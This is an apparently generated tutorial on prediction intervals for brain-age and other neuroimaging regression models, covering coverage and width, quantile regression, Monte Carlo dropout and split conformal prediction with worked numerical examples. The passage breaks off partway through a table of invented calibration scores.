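# Prediction intervals for regression models in neuroimaging: quantile regression, conformal prediction and how to check them

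## What a prediction interval for one person's scan means

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a three-dimensional picture of a person's brain. A regression model for neuroimaging takes this scan, or measurements extracted from it by software, and predicts a number. The number is most often the person's age, but it can also be a cognitive test score or a future value, such as the volume of the hippocampus (a structure needed for memory) at a later visit. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, predict that volume and the volume of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. A prediction interval adds a lower and an upper limit to the prediction, with a stated probability that the true value lies between them.

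In *Mind the gap*, de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022) fitted a typical model of age to 37,156 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They predicted age from the volume, surface area and thickness of regions of the cortex, and the volumes of structures beneath it. They split the participants into ten parts, trained a model on nine and predicted the ages in the tenth, repeating this until every participant had a prediction from a model trained without that person's data. The mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of direction, was 4.14 years.

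The age that such a model predicts is called the person's brain age, and the brain-age gap is brain age minus actual age. Someone aged 63 with a brain age of 70 has a gap of +7 years, which psychiatric studies such as *MRI-derived estimation of biological aging in patients with affective disorders* (2025) interpret as accelerated ageing. Researchers already know a person's actual age before the scan, but they predict it because a brain's biological age has no clear definition or measurement, as *Quantifying uncertainty in brain-predicted age using scalar-on-image quantile regression* (Palma, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2020) points out. An interval around a brain age can therefore be checked only against the person's actual age, and it succeeds when it contains that age.

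### Why an average error is not enough

Suppose a model predicts an age of 70 for two people who are both 63, with an interval of 66 to 74 for one and 60 to 80 for the other. Both have a gap of seven years between predicted and actual age, and the model's average error gives both the same margin of about four years. But 63 lies outside the first interval and inside the second, so only the first person's age is unusual for a scan like theirs, and a clinician would be wrong to treat the two gaps alike. For this reason, the model of Palma and colleagues gives intervals whose width varies from person to person. Ernsting, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability*, go further and argue that the gap alone supports only comparisons between groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers.

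The average error can also be misleading about the model as a whole. When de Lange and colleagues repeated their analysis on 622 people from Cam-CAN, a study of ageing in Cambridge, the mean absolute error rose to 7.40 years, even though predicted and actual age correlated more strongly than in UK Biobank (0.87 against 0.73). The error was larger mostly because Cam-CAN has a wider age range, 18 to 87 compared with 45 to 82 in UK Biobank. When the range is narrow, a model can keep its errors fairly small by guessing near the middle.

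A mean gap near zero across a whole test set also doesn't rule out a large mean gap in a particular group. In one UK Biobank test set spanning all ages, the mean gap was −0.05 years overall but −6.42 years among participants aged 65 and over. Predictions from a model with imperfect information are pulled towards the middle of the ages in its training data, so the model underestimates the ages of the oldest people on average.

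### An interval for a person and an interval for a mean

A prediction interval gives a range for one person's age, unlike the more familiar confidence interval for a mean. Suppose 400 people have scans with identical measurements, and their ages have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 years. A 90% confidence interval for the mean age of all such people is 70 ± 1.645 × 5/√400, or 69.6 to 70.4. If ages follow a bell curve, a 90% prediction interval for the next such person is about 70 ± 1.645 × 5, or 61.8 to 78.2. With 40,000 people, the confidence interval would shrink to 70 ± 0.04, but the prediction interval would stay about the same because people with identical measurements would still differ in age.

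No study has 400 people with identical scans, so a model uses data from people with similar scans and assumes that the mean changes smoothly with the scan features. The confidence interval for the mean is narrow because of that assumption. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove that when scan features vary continuously, a confidence interval that is valid for every possible distribution of the data must also contain the individual's own value at the stated rate, so it is no longer narrower than a prediction interval.

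Researchers use the terms "confidence interval" and "prediction interval" loosely. Ernsting and colleagues, for instance, write "confidence interval" for limits meant to contain one person's age. The important distinction is between limits for a person and limits for an average.

### Nominal level, coverage and width

X denotes the measurements from a scan, Y the true value, and L(X) and U(X) the lower and upper limits of the interval. The nominal level, 1 − α, is the probability with which the interval is meant to contain Y, so a 90% interval has α = 0.10. Coverage is the share of people for whom L(X) ≤ Y ≤ U(X). If 90% intervals for 500 people contain the true value for 430 of them, the coverage is 86%, which is below the nominal 90%. Width is U(X) − L(X), measured in years for age and in cubic millimetres for a volume.

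In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Brain Age Predictions via Conformal Prediction*, Samanta, Shafiei and colleagues (2026) built 90% intervals for people aged 6 to 22. They used conformal prediction, a family of methods that sets the limits using the model's errors on people kept out of training. Over 100 repeated splits of the data, the median coverage was 91%, with a width of 7.36 years. The root mean square error, an average that weights large errors more heavily, was 2.20 years. The width and the error are consistent, since normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.20 years would need a 90% interval about 2 × 1.645 × 2.20 = 7.2 years wide.

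Coverage alone cannot show whether an interval width of 7.36 years is good. Predicting "6 to 22" for every participant would cover all of them without using the scans, at a width of 16 years. The real intervals are a bit less than half as wide, so the scans do contribute something, but for a child of ten an interval of that size runs from early primary school to the teens. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an even less informative rule, which is useless but has exactly 90% coverage because it returns the entire number line with probability 90% and nothing at all with probability 10%.

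Width alone is also a poor way to judge prediction intervals. A method that predicts "70.0 to 70.1" for everybody gives very narrow intervals that are almost always wrong. Comparing widths is informative only when the methods reach about the same coverage on the same people.

### Two sources of uncertainty

One person might get an interval of 66 to 74 and another 60 to 80, partly because people with the same scan can differ in age. Statisticians call this variation aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty. *Imaging-derived biological age across multiple organs links to mortality* (2026) points out for several organs that two similar-looking ones can belong to people of different ages. Head movement and scanner noise add to the uncertainty. Training on more people does not remove it, but a second kind of scan might reduce it by separating people who look the same on the first.

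The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the model has learned. Pakravan (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, describes it as a question of whether the model was trained on enough similar cases. If the training data contain 3,000 people in their sixties and 20 in their nineties, predictions for people in their nineties rest on very little data, and a different 20 people could have produced a noticeably different model. More training data from people similar to the one scanned does reduce this part.

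Suppose the aleatory part has a standard deviation of 4 years and the epistemic part 3 years. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(16 + 9) = 5 years and a 90% interval is the prediction ± 8.2 years. Intervals based only on the aleatory part would be ± 6.6 years and would cover about 81% of people. Ten times as much training data might cut the epistemic part to about 1 year, but the total would still be 4.1 years.

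Ernsting, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-Aware, Shareable and Transparent Neural Network Architecture for Brain-Age Modeling*, found the same problem in real data, where counting only one kind of uncertainty gave intervals that were systematically too narrow. They also showed that accounting for uncertainty can change a study's findings. In their German sample, the brain-age gap was associated with body mass index (p = 0.008), but the association was no longer significant (p = 0.70) when they divided each person's gap by the standard deviation of that person's predictive distribution. In a comparison of depressed patients with a population sample, the same adjustment made a non-significant difference significant (p = 0.20 before, 0.018 after). A large gap can therefore reflect an uncertain prediction rather than an unusual brain, though these results do not prove that the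 association with body mass index was spurious, because a rescaled gap is a different quantity from a raw one.

A prediction interval has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty, but its width does not reveal how much of each it contains.

### Training, calibration and test sets

Researchers need three separate groups of participants to build and check an interval. They fit the base model on the training set, adjust the interval's limits on the calibration set, and measure coverage and width on the test set.

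Suppose the raw 90% limits contain the true age of only 840 of 1,000 calibration people. Moving both limits outward by 1.5 years raises the count to just over 900, so the researcher widens every later interval by 1.5 years on each side. In a test set of 500 people, the adjusted intervals contain 447 true ages, or 89.4%. Only the test figure is evidence of how often the intervals will contain a new person's age. The model was fitted to the training people, and a flexible enough model could reproduce their ages with no error. The calibration figure isn't evidence either, because the researcher chose 1.5 years to bring it to 90%.

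Ernsting and colleagues used this arrangement in their 2023 study of 10,691 participants from the German National Cohort. They set 1,000 participants aside for calibration, trained on the rest, and then used four other data sets with 6,103 people in total. All of one person's scans have to go in the same set. If someone's first scan is in the training set and their second is in the calibration set, the model will do better on the second scan than it would on a new person's, and the adjustment will be too small.

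### Exchangeability

Applying those 1.5 years to a new person assumes exchangeability, which informally means that the calibration people and the new person were equally likely to turn up in any order. Suppose there are nine calibration people and one newcomer. If the ten are exchangeable and no two errors tie, the newcomer has a 1 in 10 chance of having the largest error. Limits set by the largest of the nine calibration errors will therefore miss the newcomer 10% of the time. The conformal guarantee generalises this count. If the newcomer's scanner adds three years to every predicted age, the chance is no longer 1 in 10, and the new chance can't be worked out from the nine calibration people.

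People can be exchangeable without being independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that drawing them at random from one fixed list is enough, so a random split of a single cohort guarantees exchangeability. Good coverage on such a split is therefore weak evidence of good coverage at another hospital. The 2021 model of Ernsting and colleagues had a median error of 2.95 years in cross-validation on its German cohort, but 8.39 years on 179 people aged 18 to 28 in a data set from Beijing Normal University.

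### Marginal and conditional coverage

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee P(L(X) ≤ Y ≤ U(X)) ≥ 1 − α applies only to marginal coverage, which is averaged over the whole population. Conditional coverage is the probability that the interval contains Y within a specified group, or for people with specified scan features. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) illustrates the difference with a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Intervals that always succeed in group A and always fail in group B have a marginal coverage of 90%. A milder difference between groups is easier to miss. If 90% intervals cover 740 of 800 people under 75 and 160 of 200 people aged 75 or older, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage among the older people is 80%.

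The average is also over the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn, so the intervals from any one set have long-run coverage somewhat above or below the target. With 1,000 people in the calibration set and a 90% target, that coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when features vary continuously, any method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible scan, under every distribution, must return intervals of infinite average width. A patient who hears "90%" probably imagines this guarantee, but intervals of finite average width can offer it only under further assumptions. Coverage within a few broad groups is a more modest aim, and is achievable with enough calibration people in each group.

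Published papers do not always distinguish marginal coverage from coverage for each person. Ernsting and colleagues write that their guarantees "hold for every participant", but the inequality they rely on is marginal, and pooled coverage on test data cannot establish a guarantee for each person. *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples* (2026) is more careful. It covers reference intervals, the ranges of a brain measurement expected in healthy people of a given age and sex, and warns that controlling the error rate over all participants does not control it within age and sex groups.

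### Three questions to ask of any interval

Interpreting an interval such as "66 to 74" therefore requires knowing how it was produced, whom it was checked on, and whom it is being used for. Samanta and colleagues applied conformal prediction to models of structural and functional MRI, and checked their intervals on repeated splits of one collection, the Reproducible Brain Charts, with participants aged 6 to 22. For another 15-year-old from that collection, 91% coverage is a reasonable expectation, although that figure is an average. There is much less reason to expect it for a 15-year-old scanned on a machine unlike any in the collection, and the check provides no evidence about coverage for a 40-year-old.

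## Estimating the limits from the scan with quantile regression

The earlier interval of 61.8 to 78.2 years came from a mean, a standard deviation and the assumption that ages follow a bell curve. Quantile regression doesn't make that assumption and instead fits one model to the lower limit and another to the upper limit, using data from the same training participants. These can be the same kinds of models used for ordinary regression, from a straight line to a neural network. Only the loss, the penalty that training reduces, is different.

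### The pinball loss

Ordinary regression squares each error, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean. Quantile regression uses the pinball loss instead, which Nava and Sigrist (2026), in *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression*, trace to work by Koenker and Bassett in 1978. For a true value y, a predicted limit q and a level τ between 0 and 1, the loss is

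τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a limit one year below the person's age and 0.05 for a limit one year above it. Because the loss is 19 times as large when the limit is a year too low as when it is a year too high, training raises the limit until few people's ages are above it.

The total penalty is lowest when 5% of people are older than the limit. If 90 of 100 people with the same scan are younger than the current limit, raising it slightly reduces the penalty by 0.95 per year for each of the 10 people above it, or 9.5 in total, and adds 0.05 per year for each of the 90 below, or 4.5. The limit should therefore go up. Once 95 people are below it, the reduction (5 × 0.95) and the increase (95 × 0.05) are both 4.75, so raising it further doesn't help. With 97 below, the reduction would be only 2.85 and the increase 4.85, so the limit should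 come down.

More generally, let F(q) be the share of people whose value is below q. Raising q changes the average loss at the rate (1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)), which simplifies to F(q) − τ. The loss is lowest where this rate is zero, at F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. At τ = 0.5 the two kinds of error have equal weight, and the minimum is at the median.

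### From two quantiles to an interval

For a 90% interval, the researcher fits the 0.05 quantile as the lower limit and the 0.95 quantile as the upper limit. If both fits are right, 5% of people with a given scan are younger than the lower limit and 5% are older than the upper one. Levels of 0.02 and 0.92 would also enclose 90%, but researchers usually choose equal tails. A third fit, at 0.5, gives the point prediction.

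Real data sets don't contain 100 people with the same scan, so the model has to assume how each quantile changes with the scan features. The simplest assumption is a straight line. Suppose the only feature is the volume x of the ventricles in millilitres, which tends to grow with age, and the fitted limits are

lower = 52 + 0.3x and upper = 64 + 0.4x.

Someone with 20 ml gets an interval of 58 to 72, 14 years wide, and someone with 50 ml gets 67 to 84, 17 years wide. The widths differ because the lines for the lower and upper limits have different slopes. If ages were equally spread out at every ventricular volume, the slopes would be equal and everyone would get the same width. A standard regression interval assumes this equal spread by using one residual standard deviation for everybody, whereas quantile regression estimates the two slopes separately. Its limits can also be at unequal distances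 from the median, which suits a skewed distribution.

An example from outside medicine suggests that such widths are informative. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) used the pinball loss at 0.05 and 0.95 to predict the number of fungal species in soil samples. The average width rose from 61 species in the quarter of samples with the lowest predicted counts to 202 in the quarter with the highest, and the widths had a correlation of 0.47 with the size of the errors. Coverage stayed between 84% and 87%, so the intervals were a little too narrow throughout to reach the intended 90%.

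### An early example with whole-brain images

Palma and colleagues applied quantile regression to brain images from 229 cognitively normal people aged 60 to 90 in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study. Software had stretched each person's brain image to fit a common template and recorded, at every voxel (a cube one millimetre across), whether the tissue was larger or smaller than the template's. Each person therefore had just over 2 million values. With so many more values than people, a regression with a separate coefficient for each voxel could fit the training ages perfectly with infinitely many different sets of coefficients, so the researchers first had to reduce the number of values per person.

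They first described each image as a weighted sum of 2,694 smooth bumps, called B-splines, spaced 12 mm apart. The weights preserved about 96% of the variation in an image. Principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of difference among a set of brains, then reduced these weights to 54 scores per person. The first pattern was mainly the size of the ventricles, and the second was roughly the size of the whole brain.

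In the last step, Palma and colleagues fitted a linear quantile regression of age on the 54 scores, at levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. They minimized the pinball loss plus a LASSO penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty shrinks all the coefficients and sets some to exactly zero, so each level can keep different patterns. Mapping the coefficients back onto the brain showed that the lower limit depended mostly on the ventricles, while the upper limit depended more on the upper cortex, the cerebellum and the left temporal lobe. Two people with the same predicted age can therefore get intervals of different widths.

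Palma and colleagues got a mean absolute error of 3.49 years in ten-fold cross-validation. But half of the volunteers were between 72.3 and 78.5 years old, so guessing 75.6 for everyone would have been off by at most 3.3 years for half of them. The correlation between predicted and actual age was only 0.48.

The 90% intervals covered 86% of the volunteers, a shortfall that could partly be chance in a sample of 229. About 5% of the volunteers were younger than their lower limit, as intended, and about 9% were older than their upper limit, so nearly all of the shortfall was at the upper end. Palma and colleagues repeated the analysis with other spline spacings, other numbers of components and an 80% target, and coverage never exceeded the nominal level. These repeats used the same 229 people, so they are not independent evidence, but the consistent shortfall still needs to be explained.

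### Why fitted limits tend to be too narrow

Only one person in twenty should fall beyond each limit, so a handful of people determine its position. Each round of ten-fold cross-validation trains on about 206 of the 229 volunteers, of whom about ten should be above the upper limit. With n people, the standard error of an estimated τ-quantile is approximately √(τ(1 − τ)/n) divided by the probability density at that quantile. If the volunteers' ages followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years and the model ignored the scans, the standard error would be 0.44 years for the median and 0.74 years for the 0.95 quantile. Both limits are less certain when the model also has to estimate the effects of dozens of scan features.

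These errors lower coverage on average, even when they are equally likely to be too high or too low. In the same example, the upper limit should be 8.2 years above the centre. If it is 2 years too low, 10.7% of people are above it, and if it is 2 years too high, 2.0% are. The average is 6.3% rather than 5%, because more people are just inside the limit than just outside it. With the same error in the lower limit, average coverage is about 87%. This is only an illustration, and Palma and colleagues suggest that the type of penalty and the number of folds may also have affected their coverage.

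Coverage in the training data does not reveal the problem. A linear quantile regression without a penalty leaves at most 5% of the training people above the 0.95 line, however many features it uses, because otherwise raising the line would reduce the loss. Likewise, at most 5% fall below the 0.05 line. Unless the lines cross, the interval therefore contains at least 90% of the training people, even if the features are pure noise. With 50 features and 206 people, each line would typically pass exactly through 51 of them. A penalty reduces this overfitting but also pulls the limits towards the same values for everyone.

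The limits are least reliable where the training data are sparse. Only a quarter of the volunteers, about 57 people, were younger than 72.3. Palma and colleagues found that people younger than their lower limit were mostly at the young end of the sample. They suggest this could be because there were too few people under 70 to estimate an extreme quantile well, or because of the regression approach itself. The second reason would apply even if the quantiles were estimated perfectly. If most people with a certain kind of scan are in their seventies, a correct interval will be centred there and may well miss a 61-year-old with the same kind of scan.

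### Crossing quantiles

Fitting each level separately can also put the limits in the wrong order. Suppose the lower limit is 50 + 0.5x and the upper limit is 70 + 0.2x, where x is the ventricular volume. At 20 ml the interval is 60 to 74. At 80 ml the lower limit is 90 and the upper limit is 86, which is impossible for true quantiles. Straight lines with different slopes always cross, but this does no harm if nobody has a ventricular volume in the range where the limits are reversed.

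Crossing is rare for levels as far apart as 0.05 and 0.95. Palma and colleagues found it in 1 of the 796 people for whom they made predictions, including patients. It is more likely for levels close together, such as 0.90 and 0.95. One repair is to sort the fitted values, which turns 90 and 86 into an interval of 86 to 90. But four years is still suspiciously narrow for a scan unlike most of the training data. Limits that come close without crossing are just as suspicious, and checking the order won't find them.

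One model can also learn all the levels together. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUTCC*, gave a network the level τ as an extra input and drew a new τ at random at each training step. Their task was image reconstruction, including MRI, so the network predicted quantiles for every pixel. Crossing was rare because all levels used the same weights, and it happened mostly in the background of the images.

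### One network for 101 quantiles

The network in *An Uncertainty-Aware, Shareable and Transparent Neural Network Architecture for Brain-Age Modeling* (Hahn, Ernsting and colleagues, 2022) also learns the quantiles together. It passes the grey-matter voxels of a scan through a single layer of 32 units and returns the quantiles of age at 101 equally spaced levels. Its training loss is the pinball loss averaged over all people and all 101 levels, which is called composite quantile regression. The formula does not prevent quantiles from crossing, but Hahn and colleagues found no crossing among more than 1.48 billion predicted quantiles.

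Quantiles from a single trained network describe how much people with similar scans differ in age, which is the aleatory part of the uncertainty. They leave out the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing the network's weights exactly. Hahn and colleagues added this part with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off units at random, here with a probability of 20%, and is usually active only during training, to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it active during prediction, so the same scan gives a slightly different output each time.

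For every scan they drew 1,000 predictions, each with a random level τ and a random set of units switched off. The median of the draws is the predicted brain age, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty. Suppose one set of active units gives a 90% interval of 62 to 76 and another gives 66 to 80. If both distributions are bell-shaped, pooling draws from the two gives an interval of about 63 to 79, which is wider than either. The pooled interval widens as the predictions depend more on which units are active.

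Hahn and colleagues trained the network on 10,691 scans from the German National Cohort. They first left out one of the ten recruitment centres at a time and predicted the ages of the people scanned there. The median absolute error was 2.94 years, compared with 3.05 for Gaussian process regression and 3.10 for an otherwise identical network without the uncertainty estimates. On 4,004 scans from three other data sets, the error ranged from 3.45 to 4.57 years, and the network without uncertainty estimates did slightly better on two of the three. Estimating a whole distribution therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all.

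These are median errors, so they can't be compared directly with the mean error of Palma and colleagues. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median absolute error of 2.95 years corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 3.5 years, which matches the 3.49 years in ADNI. But the German participants were 20 to 72 years old, and predicting age to within 3.5 years is harder over a range of 52 years than over a range of 30.

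The network's intervals had close to the intended coverage in the German cohort and in one of the outside data sets. In the other two, its intervals were better than those of relevance vector regression, an older method common in brain-age research. The network needs both dropout and quantiles, because Hahn and colleagues found that either one alone gave intervals that were too narrow. They did not test the network on a large sample of people over 72, for whom it would have to extrapolate.

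### Quantile forests

A random forest can produce quantiles without the pinball loss. Each of its hundreds of decision trees sorts the training people into small groups, called leaves, using a series of tests on their scan features. An ordinary forest finds the new person's leaf in each tree and averages the ages there. A quantile forest instead weights each training person by how often they share a leaf with the new person, and uses the weighted ages to estimate the whole distribution.

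Suppose 40 people in the training data have a weight of 1/40 each and everyone else has none. The 0.05 quantile is then the age of the second youngest of the 40, and the 0.95 quantile is the age of the third oldest. The quantiles can't cross because they all come from one distribution. The method assumes that people who end up in the same leaves have similar age distributions. It doesn't assume a shape for those distributions, but each limit depends on two or three people, and no limit can be outside the range of ages in the training data. Palma and colleagues note that quantile forests also lack the interpretability of their own approach.

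### Other sources of raw width

A common alternative to predicting quantiles in brain models is a network with two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which give a 90% interval of μ ± 1.645σ. *Imaging-derived biological age across multiple organs links to mortality* uses a network of this type. The usual training loss is log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), which penalises a σ that is too small or too large. For people whose predictions are typically wrong by 4 years, the loss is 2.69 at σ = 2, 1.89 at σ = 4 and 2.20 at σ = 8, so the network learns to give them a σ near 4. The interval assumes a normal distribution around every prediction. If the true distribution is skewed, most of the values outside the interval will be on one side. Like a single set of quantiles, σ covers only aleatory uncertainty.

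A Gaussian process assumes that people with similar scans have similar ages, and a formula called a kernel sets how quickly the expected similarity in age fades as scans become more different. The interval widens for scans far from any in the training set, so it includes epistemic uncertainty. Standard versions also assume bell-shaped noise of the same size for everyone, although Nava and Sigrist's method combines a Gaussian process with the pinball loss and does not assume bell-shaped noise. Hahn and colleagues found that the Gaussian process intervals were much too wide in every data set, which they attribute to the very large number of voxels relative to people. The intervals were probably too wide because, with so many voxels, nearly every scan is far from every other.

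The interval's width can also come only from the spread of repeated predictions with dropout, or from the spread of predictions across an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained from different random starting points or on different resamples of the data. Both methods capture only disagreement between models. Suppose five networks predict 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72 for the same person. These predictions have a standard deviation of 1.4 years, which gives an interval of 70 ± 2.3. If people with this scan also differ in age with a standard deviation of 4 years, the total standard deviation is √(16 + 2) = 4.2 years and the interval should be 70 ± 7.0. The narrower interval would cover only about 42% of people.

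The remedy is for each network to output a variance as well as a mean. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) describes ensembles that combine their networks' Gaussian outputs into a mixture. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) does the same with five networks and uses a similar design for dropout. Readers therefore cannot tell which kinds of uncertainty a model's intervals include just because its description says "ensemble" or "dropout".

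### Comparisons on brain data

Tassopoulou and colleagues compared five sources of raw width by predicting later hippocampal and ventricular volumes in one data set of 2,200 people. They measured how often the raw 90% limits contained the true values, averaged over ten random splits. Two models based on Gaussian processes covered noticeably more than 90%. Quantile regression, dropout and an ensemble trained on resampled data all covered less. The pattern was similar for 95% and 99% limits.

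Dropout and the ensemble unsurprisingly fell short, because Tassopoulou and colleagues took the interval widths only from the spread of repeated predictions. The result for quantile regression is harder to interpret, because they counted a person as covered only if every later visit was inside the limits. If a person has four visits, each with an independent 90% chance of being covered, all four will be covered only 66% of the time, so even perfect quantiles for single visits would have failed this test.

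Their quantile model also assumed a normal distribution, since it converted the distance between two quantiles into a standard deviation and calculated the limits from that. They give the 10th and 90th percentiles and a multiplier of 1.645 as examples. If they used these together, the limits labelled 90% were really 80% limits. The comparison is therefore better evidence that raw limits need checking than that quantile regression is worse than a Gaussian process.

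*Brain-PACE* (Maddox, Newman and colleagues, 2026) predicts the time between two scans of the same person. Its network divides the range from 0 to 8 years into 80 bins and assigns a probability to each, so it can represent a distribution of any shape. The loss compares the predicted and target cumulative distributions. When the target is a single value, this is equivalent to averaging the pinball loss over all quantile levels, so the method is closely related to composite quantile regression. Maddox and colleagues also average the outputs of five networks and check the coverage of the resulting intervals at four levels, from 50% to 95%.

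Researchers still use the network of Hahn and colleagues. *Longitudinal brain-age predictions comprising long-duration spaceflight missions* includes it among several brain-age models. *MRI-derived estimation of biological aging in patients with affective disorders* uses it partly for its uncertainty estimates, but defines the brain-age gap in the usual way. Recent work on the intervals themselves, such as that by Samanta and colleagues and by Tassopoulou and colleagues, adds a conformal step.

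### What the theory promises

Palma and colleagues explain that the coverage of a 90% quantile regression interval approaches 90% as the training set grows, provided that the quantiles really are linear functions of the features. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many people would roughly halve it. This theorem doesn't give the size of the error with 229 people, and if the true relationship is curved, coverage for some scans can stay wrong however many people join the study.

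A neural network can fit curved relationships, but this theorem does not apply to it. Hahn and colleagues called their network's uncertainty estimates "distribution-free", which is fair in that the pinball loss assumes no particular distribution, but this does not guarantee that the intervals reach their nominal level. In 2023, Ernsting and colleagues from the same group acknowledged that the estimates came with no statistical guarantee, although they had performed well in several samples, and added a conformal correction.

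## Correcting the limits with conformal prediction

Raw quantile limits can cover far fewer people than intended. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) cites another group's tests of neural networks, where the coverage of 95% intervals ranged from 95% to well below 50% depending on how the researchers tuned the training. Conformal prediction measures the shortfall on people the model has not seen and adjusts the limits to correct it. It works with any base model and doesn't assume that ages follow a particular distribution.

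### The procedure step by step

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which Romano and colleagues trace to 2002 work by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The name refers to splitting people into a training set and a calibration set.

1. Divide the labelled people at random into a training set and a calibration set of n people.
2. Fit the base model to the training set alone.
3. Calculate a nonconformity score for each calibration person. The simplest is the absolute error, the distance in years between predicted and actual age.
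4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The k-th one is the correction, written q̂.
6. For a new person, return every age that would give a score of q̂ or less. With the absolute error, this is the predicted age ± q̂.

Suppose 19 people in the calibration set have absolute errors of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.1, 4.6, 5.2, 5.8, 6.5, 7.4, 8.3 and 11.2 years. For a 90% interval, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 8.3 years. A new person with a predicted age of 70 therefore gets an interval of 61.7 to 78.3 years. The interval would be the same if the largest error were 40 years instead of 11.2.

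### Why the guarantee holds

The 19 calibration people and the newcomer make 20 people, none of whom were in the model's training data. One fixed model scores all 20 in the same way, so if the people are exchangeable, their scores are too. If no two scores tie, the newcomer's score has a 1/20 probability of taking each rank from smallest to largest.

The interval contains the newcomer's age exactly when the newcomer's score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens when fewer than 18 calibration scores are below the newcomer's, so the newcomer's score ranks from 1 to 18 among the 20. The probability is 18/20, or 90%.

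With n people in the calibration set, the same count gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). For 90% intervals, coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%, with 100 calibration people and 901/1,001, or 90.01%, with 1,000. Romano and colleagues prove both bounds. Samanta and colleagues found a median coverage of 91% on repeated splits of one collection, which is close to the coverage expected from this argument.

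Using n + 1 instead of n matters in small samples. With 20 calibration people and a 90% target, using n selects the 18th smallest score (20 × 0.9 = 18), which gives a coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%. The correct rule rounds 21 × 0.9 = 18.9 up to 19, and the 19th smallest score gives a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

The argument does not require the model to be accurate. A model that predicts 50 for everyone also gets 90% coverage, because its large errors on the calibration set produce very wide intervals. Overfitting does not invalidate the coverage either, because the scores come from people the model was not fitted to.

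The argument fails if the people in the calibration set influence the model or the choice of score. Suppose a researcher tries ten scores on the calibration set and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. That score suits those people better than it will suit a new person, so the new person's rank is no longer uniform. Preprocessing that learns from the data needs the same care. For example, Romano and colleagues standardized their features using means and variances from the training set only.

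Tied scores can only raise coverage, because the interval includes any age whose score equals q̂. But they remove the upper bound on coverage, and Romano and colleagues found unnecessarily high coverage on two data sets with many ties. Ties are likely in brain-age studies that record ages in whole years and use a quantile forest, whose limits are ages from the training data.

### The smallest usable calibration set

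The procedure uses the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, so k can't be larger than n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. The calibration set therefore needs at least 9 people for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. At these minimum sizes, q̂ is the largest calibration score.

With eight people and a 90% target, 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets the correction to infinity in this case, so the interval contains every possible age. Software that uses the largest of the eight scores returns an interval that looks normal but has a coverage of 8/9, or 88.9%. With 50 people and a 99% target, the same shortcut gives a coverage of 50/51, or 98.0%, so the intervals miss about twice as often as intended.

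The guarantee is valid with nine calibration people, the minimum for a 90% target, but q̂ is then the largest of the nine scores, so one badly processed scan can widen everyone's interval. With 1,000 calibration people, 99 have scores above q̂, so no single scan has much influence.

### Three scores on the same people

The guarantee is the same for any score the researcher fixes in advance, but the choice of score determines who gets a wide interval and who gets a narrow one. The table below shows a calibration set of nine invented people. For each person, the base model gives a predicted age, a predicted spread (the estimated standard deviation of ages around the prediction) and raw 90% limits.

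| Person | Actual age | Predicted age | Predicted spread | Raw limits | Absolute error | Error ÷ spread | Distance outside raw limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 65 | 2 | 62 to 69 | 1 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| B | 71 | 68 | 2 | 65 to 72 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 2 | 58.5 to 65 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| D | 75 | 71 | 2 | 68 to 73.7 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| E | 67 | 67 | 2 | 64 to 70 | 0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
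| F | 62 | 70 | 5 | 62.5 to 79 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| G | 78 | 72 | 5 | 64 to 80 | 6 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| H | 70 | 66 | 5 | 58 to 75 | 4 | 0.8 | −5.0 |
| I | 80 | 71 | 5 | 63 to 79.2 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

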